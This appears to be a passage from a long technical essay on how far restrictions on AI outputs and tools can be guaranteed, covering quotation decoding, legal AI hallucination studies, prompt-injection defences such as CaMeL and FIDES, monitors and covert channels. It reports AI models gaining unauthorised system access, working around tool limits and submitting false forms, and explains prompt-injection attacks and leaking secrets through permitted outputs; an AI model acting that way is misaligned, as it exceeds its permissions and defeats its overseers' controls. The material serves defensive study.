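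In aircraft maintenance, a paraphrase of a certified procedure may not comply with the manual. To address this, *Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Signé, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) presents a decoder for answers that mix free text with quotations. The model writes freely until it produces an opening square bracket. A mask then allows only tokens that continue a word-for-word span from a retrieved passage, or a closing bracket, which returns the model to free writing. In tests with three open models, between 98.1% and 100% of the quotations were exact, compared with 37.1% to 96.4% when the same models wrote bracketed quotations without the mask.

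A sound mask should have reached 100% every time. The researchers attribute the failures to tokens that join the bracket to the first letter of the quotation, such as "[S". The software didn't recognise these as the start of a quotation, so the model went on writing freely. JSON decoders can fail similarly when a token crosses a boundary in the grammar. A developer could close the gap by checking each finished quotation against the passages before showing it.

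On a set of medical multiple-choice questions, all of Qwen3's quotations were exact, but they contained the correct answer only 54% of the time.

A system that can quote spans of any length can also reverse the meaning of its source. If a leaflet warns "Do not take this medicine if you have a stomach ulcer", the system could quote the continuous span "take this medicine if you have a stomach ulcer" word for word. A collection of 100,000 words contains about five billion continuous spans, too many for anyone to review, but it might contain only 5,000 sentences, which a person could read in a few days. Anthropic's feature avoids this kind of reversal in ordinary text files because it cites whole sentences.

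### Restricting the model to a knowledge graph

A knowledge graph stores facts as triplets, such as (kettle, made by, Acme) and (Acme, based in, Leeds). *Graph-constrained Reasoning* (2024) converts a graph into a prefix tree, a structure that holds every permitted beginning of a path through the graph and the tokens that can follow it. Special tokens switch the mask on and off, and while it is on, the model can write only paths that exist in the graph. *Decoding on Graphs* (2024) applies the mask to one triplet at a time and uses only the part of the graph relevant to the question. It lifts the mask after each complete triplet, so the model can write any text before starting the next.

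Both methods guarantee that every triplet written under the mask is in the graph, but not that the conclusion the model draws from them is correct. A model could cite both facts about the kettle correctly and then state that the kettle was made in Leeds, even though the graph records only where the company is based.

### Legal research tools advertised as "hallucination-free"

Lawyers have tested claims about sourced answers more thoroughly than most users have, because courts can penalize them for invented citations. By early 2024 LexisNexis was advertising "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" for its research tool. A hallucination is false or unsupported text that a model presents as fact.

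In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) put 202 questions about US law to three commercial tools and to GPT-4, which answered without any documents. They registered the questions publicly beforehand, so they could not select the ones that made the tools look bad. Eighty were general research questions, 70 concerned a particular jurisdiction or period, 30 were about simple facts, and 22 contained a false premise. They graded the answers by hand. An additional grader independently rescored 48 of the answers and agreed with the original grade in 85% of cases.

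An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained false information or cited a source that did not support it, and as incomplete if it refused the question or gave no sources.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | about 1 in 6 |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | about 42% | 25% | 1 in 3 |
| Ask Practical Law AI | about 20% | 62% | about 1 in 6 |

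All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4, but a working link to a real case did not make an answer reliable. When asked about notable opinions by a fictional judge, Luther A. Wilgarten, Lexis+ AI named a real case that another judge had decided. Magesh and colleagues point out that if a working link were enough, a tool could cite *Brown v. Board of Education* after every answer and still be "hallucination-free". Dahn (2024), writing for Westlaw's owner Thomson Reuters in *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?*, also notes that people often use "hallucination" only for fabrications, which are one type of error.

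LexisNexis replied in *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* that it promised "not perfection" but that linked citations would be free of hallucinations, and that users should check any citation without a link. Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024) quotes LexisNexis's chief product officer as saying the company's own data suggested a much lower error rate. Thomson Reuters, in a statement published by infoDOCKET, objected that Ask Practical Law AI was not intended for research into statutes and cases. Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access to its Westlaw tool and granted access only after the first results appeared. It later said that the Westlaw tool was about 90% accurate in the company's own tests, and that the study included kinds of questions its customers rarely asked.

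That objection is partly right about the error rates, because Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose difficult questions and did not try to estimate how often the tools fail in everyday use. It is a weaker defense of the advertising, since one invented fact disproves a claim that a tool never invents facts. LexisNexis's narrower promise about links mostly holds up in the study, although Magesh and colleagues cite a report that in 2024 Lexis+ AI referred to cases from 2025.

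These products have changed since, and later tests don't show how they perform now. Vals AI's *VLAIR* compared three other legal tools and ChatGPT with lawyers on about 200 questions. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters did not take part, and a third large vendor, vLex, withdrew before publication. LawNext's *Vals AI’s Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that the four AI products scored between 79% and 81% for accuracy, compared with 71% for the lawyers. For source quality, the legal tools averaged 76% and ChatGPT scored 70%.

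A court case gives more recent evidence about a Thomson Reuters product, though not an error rate. In *United States v. Farris* (2026), the US Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit examined two briefs that a lawyer had drafted with Westlaw's CoCounsel. The authorities he cited were real, but three quotations did not appear in them. The main brief also said that the court had reversed a sentence increase in an earlier case, when it had actually upheld the increase. The lawyer had spent six hours on the first draft himself, but he conceded that the AI had produced the false quotations. The court removed him from the case and refused to pay him for the appeal.

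### Whether the cited passage supports the answer

Copying the quotations with ordinary software would have prevented the false quotations in *Farris*, but not the misstatement of the earlier ruling. To catch such misstatements, a developer might use another model to compare each statement with its source. That model is a classifier, so the evidence for its reliability is a measured error rate.

Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, tested whether models could tell if a court decision supported a claim, contradicted it, or did neither. They used 3,396 claims about decisions of the New York State Court of Appeals and gave the models the full decision each time. The strongest models were right up to 97% of the time. Missing support was harder to detect than contradiction, and accuracy was lowest on claims that mentioned a plausible precedent the decision never cited.

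In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) set a harder task by altering real citations, sometimes changing only the page number. Fourteen model configurations caught 93% to 100% of citations to an unrelated case. In court opinions they caught only 37% to 61% of the wrong pages, because they tended to accept a page that discussed the right topic. Stricter checking also meant rejecting more valid citations. GPT-4o caught 60.6% of the wrong pages but rejected 34.9% of valid citations, while Claude Opus 4.6 caught 36.5% and rejected 4.1%. Legal analysts agreed with the study's labels only 84% to 88% of the time, so some of the altered pages may have supported the claim by chance. Newer models may do better.

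A cited passage can also support an answer that the system wrote without using it. Magesh and colleagues suspect that Westlaw's tool wrote its statements first and added citations afterwards, leaving out cases that Westlaw had flagged as no longer good law. In numerous answers, the tool repeated a rule from an overruled or reversed case and gave no citation. If they are right, the restriction applied only to the citations, and it removed the clue that would have led a reader to the error. A developer who claims that an assistant can say only what its documents contain therefore needs a mechanism that restricts the text itself.

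### When accurate quotations mislead

Suppose the leaflet for an invented painkiller contains these sentences:

- This medicine relieves headaches within an hour.
- Take one tablet with water.
- Do not take this medicine if you have a stomach ulcer.

A customer of an online pharmacy writes, "I have a stomach ulcer and a headache. Will this help?" The assistant replies with the first sentence of the medicine's leaflet. The source exists, the quotation is exact, and it supports the statement that the medicine relieves headaches. But the reply omits the leaflet's warning that people with stomach ulcers should avoid the medicine, so the customer may take it.

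Every mechanism described above permits this reply, because they all check what an answer contains but not what it omits. Software that copies passages by identifier can copy one sentence and omit the others. An index contains the sentence about headaches, and a knowledge graph could contain the triplet (medicine, relieves, headache).

Magesh and colleagues found that Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against camping on state land and cited *Byrd v. State*. It did not mention that the court in that case had struck the law down.

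Systems that only copy text still often leave out relevant parts. *ACL-Verbatim* (2026) describes a question-answering system that builds answers from passages extracted from more than 100,000 research papers, and calls the approach "hallucination-free". One of the models trained for it selected only 45% of the words annotators marked as relevant. Few of those omissions would be dangerous, but a claim of exact copying provides no evidence about which ones are.

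The pharmacy can prevent the error by having ordinary software add the leaflet's whole section on who should not take the medicine whenever an answer quotes any part of that leaflet. This works because the developer knows where the warnings appear in each leaflet. It would not work for court judgments, where the sentence that changes the meaning of the rest has no fixed place. It would also miss a warning that appears only as a picture, because the extracted text would not include it. Customers may also skip a long warning that appears under every answer.

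### Outdated, false and planted documents

An exact quotation is only as reliable as the document it comes from. If a shop's old policy allowed returns for 90 days and the current one allows 30, an assistant with both documents can quote the old one exactly and still mislead a customer.

In Magesh and colleagues' study, sources that did not apply to the question contributed to 38% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinated answers and 34% of Ask Practical Law AI's. Some came from the wrong court or jurisdiction, and others had been overruled. In an earlier trial, Lexis+ AI cited a case that was still valid but repeated its description of an abortion ruling that the US Supreme Court had overturned in 2022. Checking the status of the cited case would not have revealed this error. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a legal answer should be judged by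 whether its source both supports the statement and has authority in the relevant jurisdiction and court at the relevant date.

Software can enforce some of these conditions if people record the necessary facts. For example, the shop can give each policy a start and end date and exclude expired policies from the search. But a person still has to notice that a new policy replaces one paragraph of an old one, or that a manual gives the wrong voltage.

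An outsider may also be able to add a false document. If the collection includes product reviews, a customer can post a false claim that the shop pays $800 for every late parcel. The assistant might then quote the claim exactly, making it look as if the shop backs it. A planted document can also contain instructions aimed at the model, which are more dangerous when the system can call tools.

Labels don't solve this by themselves. Anthropic's sample code includes the label "This is a trustworthy document" in the model's input, but the developer writes that label and could attach it to any document. Developers get firmer protection by admitting only documents that a named employee has approved and recording each approval. They can't do this for an assistant that searches the open web. Such an assistant may quote anything anyone publishes, so restricting it to quotations excludes almost nothing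 in advance.

### What a checkable quotation is worth

Sourced answers are easier to check than unsourced ones because the reader can look up the source and find the mistake. Thomson Reuters says that users of its own tool can typically identify inaccurate answers quickly from the references listed. In *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, written for the Free Law Project, Hicks (2026) agrees that court records expose many of AI's legal mistakes. The judges in *Farris* could show that the quotations were false because the briefs named their supposed sources.

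A randomised trial reported in *AI-Powered Lawyering* also offers some support. Law students completed six legal tasks with a retrieval-based tool, with OpenAI's o1-preview model, or without AI. Both AI tools improved the quality of the work. According to AI World's *Legal AI past the productivity question* (2026), work done with the retrieval-based tool had about the same rate of hallucinations as work done without AI, whereas o1-preview introduced new ones. The two tools differed in other ways, so the trial can't show how much of the difference in hallucinations came from the retrieved sources.

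The advantage depends on readers who check, and many don't. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a public tracker with 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. Checking also takes time and access, and Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) warn in *Who Checks the Citations?* that people without subscriptions to commercial legal databases are at a disadvantage. When they tried to automate the work, GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors they had inserted into excerpts from briefs, but it needed an average of 15.3 steps per excerpt and raised many false alarms.

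Omissions are harder for readers to find, because a quotation doesn't show the sentences around it. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) therefore focuses on showing lawyers what a summary has left out, as well as which of its claims lack support. A pharmacy could similarly open the full leaflet beside each answer, with the warnings in view. If its safety case relied on customers reading the warnings, the pharmacy would need to measure how many did.

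## Restricting which tools a system can call

A planted document can do more harm when the system that reads it has tools, because the system's outputs then include actions such as sending money, changing a record or running a program. The forbidden output may itself be an action. A tool restriction limits which external functions the system can call, or which arguments it can pass to them.

A model can't carry out a tool call by itself. In the usual loop, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), the application sends the model the conversation and a description of the available tools. The model answers with either text or a request to call a tool. If the model requests a call, the application runs it, adds the result to the conversation and queries the model again. This repeats until the model gives a final answer. A developer can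 therefore place a check between the request and the action, and the check applies whatever the model writes.

### Where each limit takes effect

| Restriction | Example in the shop | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Allowlist | The assistant may only look up orders and send refunds | The application that runs tool calls |
| Argument schema | The amount must be a whole number from 0 to 500 | The decoder, or a check inside the tool |
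| User permissions | The assistant may only open the logged-in customer's orders | The shop's database |
| Sandbox | Code that the model writes may only read one folder | The operating system or a virtual machine |
| Network limit | The assistant's computer may only connect to the payment service | A firewall |

An allowlist names the tools that the application will run. The application must reject requests for any other tool, even one left out of the description given to the model, because the model might still generate that tool's name.

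An argument schema limits what a system can put in each call. *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues, 2026) used constrained decoding to eliminate illegal addresses, methods and arguments in calls to web services. As with other valid records, a legal call can still be the wrong one.

Permissions tied to the user take effect further from the model. If the application connects to the database with an account that can open only the current customer's orders, the database rejects a request for anyone else's order, even when the model and the application are both at fault. Willison mentions similar limits in PostgreSQL, a database program that can restrict an account to reading data and cancel queries that run too long.

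A sandbox is a closed environment for running code. Louf calls sandboxes "necessary but not sufficient", because they limit where an agent acts but don't stop it from misusing the legitimate tools inside. Network limits have the same weakness. A firewall that allows connections to the payment service normally can't distinguish a $50 refund from a $5,000 one.

### Instructions and credentials

When a shop says that its assistant "has no access" to the store-credit tool, it may only mean that it has instructed the model in the prompt not to use the tool. If the application would still run the call, the shop is relying on the model to follow that instruction. If the assistant has no key or login that the credit system accepts, the credit system rejects the call, and an inspector can verify the claim by checking the permissions of the assistant's account.

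Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes what can happen when people mistake a restriction stated in a prompt for one that is actually in place. In tests of hacking ability, the prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test environment connected to the internet. In four incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

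The incidents were also hard to find afterwards. Anthropic found three by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but that search missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access, which contained the fourth incident. A later scan of about 481 million transcripts found no others of similar severity.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This is a useful second barrier, but a classifier can miss an attempt, so only a correctly configured network can support the claim that a model has no internet access.

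### Other ways to pay out more than $500

Suppose the shop caps its refund tool at $500, then gives the assistant a second tool that issues store credit, without a limit, to customers whose parcels arrive late. A customer who can't get an $800 refund may get $800 in credit instead, which costs the shop about as much. The refund cap still works, so it is literally true that the assistant cannot refund more than $500. But the cap no longer protects the shop, because premise 4 (every route out of the system passes through the mechanism) has failed.

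A tool that runs arbitrary code is harder to restrict. The shop might add one so that the assistant can work out delivery dates. If the computer that runs the code also holds the key to the payment service, and the firewall allows the connection, a program can send a refund request directly to that service without calling the refund tool.

A cap inside the refund tool applies only to requests that pass through that tool. If the shop puts the cap in the payment service instead, it applies to every request, including those from code. The shop could also make the service treat store credit as a payment, and it could run the code on a computer with no key and no network connection.

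A list of tools is therefore a poor description of what a system can do. The shop needs to know which credentials the system can reach and what each one permits, including operations nobody wrote a tool for.

### The confused deputy

Even a short list of capped tools leaves a problem that Norm Hardy described in 1988 in *The Confused Deputy*. A company's compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, had permission to write to a protected folder. The folder held the compiler's usage statistics and the company's billing file. Users could choose a file name for the compiler's debugging output, and one user gave the name of the billing file. The user didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let the output overwrite the billing records.

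The operating system's access check worked as designed, because it tested only whether the compiler had permission to write to the file. The compiler was running on behalf of both the company and the user, and it used the company's authority to carry out the user's request. Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable reference that both identifies a resource and grants the right to use it. If users must give the compiler a capability instead of a file name, they can't direct it to write to the billing file, because they have no capability for that file.

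An AI agent with tools is in much the same position as the compiler. The refund assistant acts with the shop's authority and reads text written by customers, reviewers and suppliers. In a prompt injection, somebody puts instructions into text that a model will process, and the model follows them. Suppose a supplier's delivery note contains a hidden instruction to credit $400 to a certain account. The supplier can't use the credit tool, but the assistant can. The tool is on the allowlist, the arguments fit the schema, and the amount is below the cap.

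Limiting the assistant to the customer's own permissions gives only partial protection. It can stop the assistant from opening other people's orders, but the shop can't let customers approve their own refunds, so the assistant needs the shop's authority to approve them.

In Louf's example, an agent reads a public GitHub post that contains hidden instructions to fetch files from a private project. The attack fails because the agent has no access to private projects. This is a sound defence when the task doesn't require such access. But an agent that has to compare a public bug report with private code does need it, so it would remain exposed.

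### What a monitor can enforce

A shop might hope to catch these attacks with a program that checks every action. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Fred Schneider worked out what such a program can achieve. He considered monitors that follow the steps of a single run and stop it before a forbidden step, and proved that they can enforce a rule only if it meets two conditions:

- Each run obeys or breaks the rule on its own, whatever would have happened in other runs.
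- A run that breaks the rule does so at a definite step, and nothing that happens later can put it right.

The $500 limit meets both, but a rule that every customer must eventually get a reply does not, because a reply could always still come later.

Rules about information flow fail for a different reason. Suppose the courier must learn nothing about a customer's complaint. The assistant reads the complaint and books a collection for Tuesday. If it would have booked Tuesday whatever the complaint said, the courier has learned nothing. But if it books Tuesday only for broken goods, the courier can infer from the date that the goods were broken. The steps of this run are the same in both cases, so a monitor that sees only this run can't distinguish them.

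A monitor can enforce a stricter rule that implies the one the shop wants. For example, it could forbid any message to the courier after the assistant reads a complaint, but that would also block harmless bookings.

Prompt injection raises the same difficulty. The shop wants to know whether the delivery note influenced the credit, but a credit that the note caused can look identical to a correct one. Several designs therefore control which data can influence an action, so that nobody has to recognise a bad action by how it looks.

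### Six design patterns

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) write that general-purpose agents built on current language models are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees. They propose limiting agents so that once an agent has read untrusted text, it is "impossible for that input to trigger any consequential actions", and they describe six ways to approach this.

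| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Write a customer message that leads to the wrong choice |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads outside data | Change the contents of a planned call |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get a document misclassified |
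| Dual model | One model plans and uses tools, while another, without tools, reads untrusted text | Corrupt the values that the second model extracts |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program that calls the tools, and software runs it on the untrusted data | Change the contents of a call |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's message before the model writes its reply | Influence the action that the model chose earlier |

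Committing to a fixed list of tool calls guarantees which actions a system can take, but not the contents of those actions. "Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections" gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to email today's schedule to the user's boss. The assistant commits to two calls, one to read the calendar and one to send an email to the boss's address. Text planted in a calendar entry can't add a recipient or a third call, but it can rewrite the email.

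### Tracking where data came from

In 2025 Debenedetti and colleagues presented CaMeL, which combines the dual-model pattern with a record of the origin of every value. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on it, explains the mechanism:

1. A planning model reads only the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of the Python language.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
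3. When the program needs something from untrusted text, the interpreter passes the text to a second model that has no tools.
4. The interpreter stores the answer as a variable, with tags that record its source and permitted uses. The planning model never sees it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against the developer's policies.

An instruction hidden in a document can change the value of a variable but can't change the plan. For example, if the delivery note supplies an account number instead of a date, the policy for the credit tool can reject any account number that came from a supplier.

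Costa and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, built a related system called FIDES. It gives each piece of data a label with two parts, one for whether the source is trusted and one for who may read the data. Labels combine when data does. A text made from x and y is trusted only if both are, and its permitted readers are

readers(xy) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y).

If an order may go to the customer and the shop's staff, and an invoice may go to the supplier and the staff, then a summary of both may go only to the staff, who are allowed to see both. It is difficult to trace which words in a prompt influenced a model's answer, so FIDES by default labels the answer as if everything the model read had influenced it.

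The software checks the labels before each call. One policy permits a consequential call only if the call and its arguments come from trusted data. Another lets a call send information only to people allowed to read it. A developer can loosen the first policy, for instance by requiring a trusted recipient for a message but allowing untrusted text in the body.

Under these rules, a single untrusted email in the conversation would block most later actions. FIDES therefore stores untrusted results in variables, as CaMeL does, and the planning model sees only the variables' names. If the planning model needs to know whether an email asks for a meeting, for example, a model without tools can read the email, and constrained decoding can limit its answer to yes or no. An attacker can still make the answer wrong, but can influence the plan only through that one bit.

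The confidentiality guarantee covers only what Costa and colleagues call explicit secrecy. If the steps the agent actually performed are repeated with different secret data, everything an outsider can read must stay the same. This prevents the agent from copying a secret into a public message, but a secret can still leak through the choice of steps, such as calling the courier only when goods are broken. The guarantee also doesn't cover timing. Costa and colleagues chose not to block leaks of this kind because doing so would essentially mean banning every tool with publicly visible effects after any tool that may read secrets, which is the strict rule from the courier example.

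### What the protection costs

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated tasks in office work, travel, banking and Slack messaging, with 36 attacker goals. An ordinary agent based on GPT-4o allowed 152 attacks to succeed, and a version that let the model discard unneeded tools at the start allowed 20. FIDES allowed 21 with its policy checks switched off and none with them on. An ordinary agent with the same checks also allowed none, so the advantage of FIDES is that it completes more tasks under those checks.

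The table gives the share of tasks that each agent completed when nobody attacked it.

| Agent (GPT-4o) | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary, with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Average completion across the four areas fell from 84% to 50% with FIDES and to 42% with checks alone. Some of the loss came from the model's mistakes. FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks with OpenAI's o1, a stronger model at the time, and current models would probably do better. Other losses are deliberate, because many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, and the checks exist to prevent untrusted text from directing actions.

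The zero excludes three attacks that AgentDojo's own scoring counted as successful against FIDES with its checks on. The researchers discounted such cases after reading them, some because the policy allowed the action and others because the attack changed only text, not the agent's actions. They had also labelled a field as untrusted whenever one of the benchmark's attacks used it. A real developer has to decide which data to trust without knowing where an attack will come from.

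A permitted action can also be a poor one. In one banking task, the agent had to change the user's password if it found a suspicious transaction. It saw a large amount, decided it was suspicious, and changed the password without reading the transaction's description. The amount was trusted data, so the policy allowed the change.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that on AgentDojo, CaMeL is much more secure than filtering tools or adding warnings to prompts, with a fairly small drop in completed tasks. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL significantly slower than lightweight defences. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) describes substantial delays as a general weakness of existing methods for tracking data. Some faster methods use another model to judge where information went, but that model is a classifier, so these methods can't support a claim that an action is impossible.

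### When the customer is the attacker

Costa and colleagues assume that the user is trusted and that attacks come from other people's data. Those assumptions suit an employee's email assistant, but in the shop the user is a customer, who may be the person trying to get $800.

If the shop labels customers' messages as untrusted, the policy on consequential calls blocks every refund customers request. The shop then has to make an exception, which security researchers call endorsement. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) defines endorsement as permitting less trusted data to influence a protected decision. In a narrow exception, the customer might select an order, the shop's software would take the price from its own records, and a model without tools would read the message and answer only whether it reports damage. A customer who lies could still get a refund, as they might from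 a human employee, but couldn't change the amount or the account.

For a customer-service chatbot, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest the action-selector pattern and context minimisation. In one example, a customer tries to manipulate a car dealer's chatbot into offering a large discount. The system turns the request into a database search, then deletes the customer's message before the model writes its reply. The model quotes the offers the search found without seeing the manipulation.

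Costa and colleagues' method, FIDES, checks only tool calls by default and treats replies to the user as harmless. A shop that is bound by what its chatbot promises would also have to check replies, which FIDES allows.

A shop could also have an employee approve each refund. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions, so this safeguard would depend on the employee's behaviour.

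### Designs from 2026

Several newer systems try to recover some of the usefulness lost to these restrictions. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes Prudentia, which takes the policies into account when it plans and separates permission to trust data from approval to perform an action. A shop could then let the assistant rely on a supplier's delivery date without letting the supplier trigger a payment. APPA checks each proposed tool call and, when a policy blocks one, looks for a permitted way to continue.

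*CaMeLoT* adds rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events, and checks them before the agent's program runs. Checking in advance can cover requirements that something must eventually happen, which Schneider showed cannot be enforced by a monitor that only watches a run. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* extends CaMeL to groups of agents, where one agent may read planted text in a database and pass it to another.

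CaMeL also depends on a model that can write a correct program, which is hard for a small model. *CapLite* (2026) is a defence for small models that doesn't require them to write security rules or plans. Its tests include a much simpler defence that repeats the user's request in the prompt. Attackers succeeded against this simpler defence in 969 of 7,432 attempts, or 13%.

### When the model looks for another way

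A model doing ordinary work may find an unguarded route, just as an attacker or a dishonest customer might. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) reports that in tests and internal use, Claude often met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. It exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, reached data that required an access token or a fee, and used outside web services to get around limits in its own tool for fetching pages. It also submitted sensitive forms on real websites when it should not have.

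Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide case* (Anderson, 2026) describes a July incident in which Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It filled in a police form indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. In a separate case, a model submitted forms to a government website instead of stopping before submission.

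Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact, and rates them as much less severe than the earlier incidents in its hacking tests. It notified the agencies. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

Like the shop's cap on refunds, the limits in the page-fetching tool applied to only one tool. The model could still get the same pages through a web service that the tool could reach. A refund assistant trying to satisfy a customer might turn to store credit in the same way, even with no attacker involved. Cutting off web access removes all such routes to the pages, including any that nobody has thought of, but the tests can then no longer show how the model behaves on the live web.

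## How permitted outputs combine into a forbidden one

Even if the shop closes every route around its mechanism, so that only permitted outputs leave the system, its claim still depends on premise 5, that permitted outputs do no forbidden harm when someone combines them or acts on them. Designers of children's online games ran into this problem decades ago, because they wanted players to talk to each other without ever saying anything upsetting.

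### Disney's safe words

In 1996 Disney asked Randy Farmer's company for advice on an online world based on its film *Hercules*, according to Farmer's article *The Untold History of Toontown's SpeedChat* (Habitat Chronicles, 2007). Farmer had helped build the early virtual worlds Habitat and WorldsAway. Disney's standard was that nobody would harass a child, even if the child didn't notice.

Someone at Disney suggested letting children build sentences from a short list of safe words. The project's manager replied that an earlier product, KA-Worlds, had tried this. Its designers had spent several weeks on menus that offered only basic grammar and harmless nouns, such as animals and cars. Then they had a 14-year-old boy try the menus, and within minutes he had built a crude innuendo about a giraffe and a rabbit.

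Disney later switched from approved words to approved sentences. SpeedChat, a 2002 feature of the online game Toontown, let players pick a topic and then a ready-made sentence. Two players could chat freely only if one entered a secret code from the other, and Disney expected children to hand over these codes in person. The menu had no sentence for passing on a code, but the game soon gave players houses to furnish, and they began arranging the furniture into letters and digits. Schneier on Security's *Ubiquity of Communication* (2007) quotes a player's guide to doing this with picture frames. In 1996, when a Disney designer proposed letting children push stone blocks around, Farmer had already pointed out that they would spell words with them.

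The giraffe sentence combined harmless words within one output. Menus of approved sentences solved that problem, because a person can read every sentence on them but could not read the roughly ten trillion sentences that ten menus of 20 words each can produce. Players sent the secret codes differently, spreading each one over many moves that revealed little alone. They also used a covert channel, a route that carries information although it was not meant for communication. That channel was the furniture, which wasn't on the SpeedChat menu, so reviewing the menu would not have revealed it.

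A reader's comment under Schneier's post describes a design that avoids this weakness. Mattel's online world for Barbie owners reportedly unlocked free chat only after a player plugged her friend's Barbie music player into her own computer, and players can't hand over a physical object by spelling out a code with furniture.

### How many messages a secret needs

A choice among N options can carry at most log₂ N bits of information, so a choice among 1,000 sentences carries up to 9.97 bits. A 16-digit number, such as a payment card number, has 10¹⁶ possible values and needs 53.2 bits. Six sentences are therefore enough to send it if the sender and reader have agreed on a code. For example, they can number the sentences from 000 to 999, so that each sentence stands for three digits.

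| What the system can choose between | Bits per output | Outputs needed for 16 digits |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 1 | 54 |
| 200 approved replies | 7.64 | 7 |
| 501 refund amounts | 8.97 | 6 |
| 1,000 sentences | 9.97 | 6 |

Cutting the list of permitted sentences from 1,000 to two makes the message only nine times as long, so a short list slows a leak but does not prevent it. The figures are upper limits, because they assume that the sender can pick any output at any time. In practice the choice is narrower, since an assistant that answered a question about a late parcel with a sentence about gift wrapping would soon look broken.

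Nobody can list all the outputs of a large grammar, but the software knows how many tokens each mask allows. Zhang and colleagues, who introduced decode-time grammars, use this to measure how much freedom a grammar leaves. If M_t is the mask at step t, then

free bits = Σ_t log₂ |M_t|.

A fixed string scores zero, because each mask contains only one token. On a task in TileLang, a language for numerical programs, loosening the grammar in three steps raised the score from 92 to 287, then 538, then 998. On simple database queries, the score was 249.8 when the model could write any column name and 17.9 when it had to choose an existing one. Letting the model make up names therefore leaves a lot of room for hidden information, as well as for mistakes.

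Zhang and colleagues compute free bits for one finished output at a time, so the score can differ from the information an output can carry. With the refund pattern from earlier and a separate token for each digit, writing "40" involves 10 × 11 × 11 possible choices, or 10.2 free bits, while writing "0" involves only 3.3. A choice among the 501 permitted amounts carries at most 8.97 bits. The highest score of any permitted output is still a safe upper limit on that information, because a grammar whose outputs all score at most b bits has at most 2^b outputs.

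### Lampson's confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes the general difficulty of running somebody else's program on private data and being sure that it can't pass the data to the program's owner. The customer's bill is one possible leak, because the owner has to see it and the program can encode data in the amount. Restricting the form of the bill can reduce the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", but reducing it to zero is much harder.

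Lampson distinguished legitimate channels such as the bill from stored data and from covert channels, which nobody intended for transferring information at all. For example, a program can vary how hard it works the computer, and another program can notice the change in speed. Other activity on the machine makes this signal noisy, but a suitable code can still get the message through, only more slowly. (By his definition, Toontown's furniture would count as stored data. The term now often covers both.)

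Lampson's remedy for the bill was to have the customer calculate it from the owner's published prices. Similarly, if software copies the refund amount from the order record, the refund assistant can no longer leak information by choosing among 501 amounts. The model may still choose whether and when to send a refund. Making the timing constant as well means having the system wait or do unnecessary work, so Lampson suggested that a customer who can accept some leakage should limit its rate instead. The limit has to be low enough for the particular secret, since even one bit per second would reveal a 16-digit number in under a minute.

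Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in even a moderately complex system. This is a serious problem for a claim that a system cannot reveal something. It matters much less for the refund limit, because a covert channel can leak information, such as a card number, but cannot issue a $501 refund.

### Building forbidden text from permitted parts

Glukhov and colleagues, whose argument about recoded text concerned a single output, also considered users who combine several. Let w be a forbidden text, e₁ to eₙ its parts, and S the structure, meaning the knowledge of how the parts fit together:

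w = S(e₁, e₂, …, eₙ).

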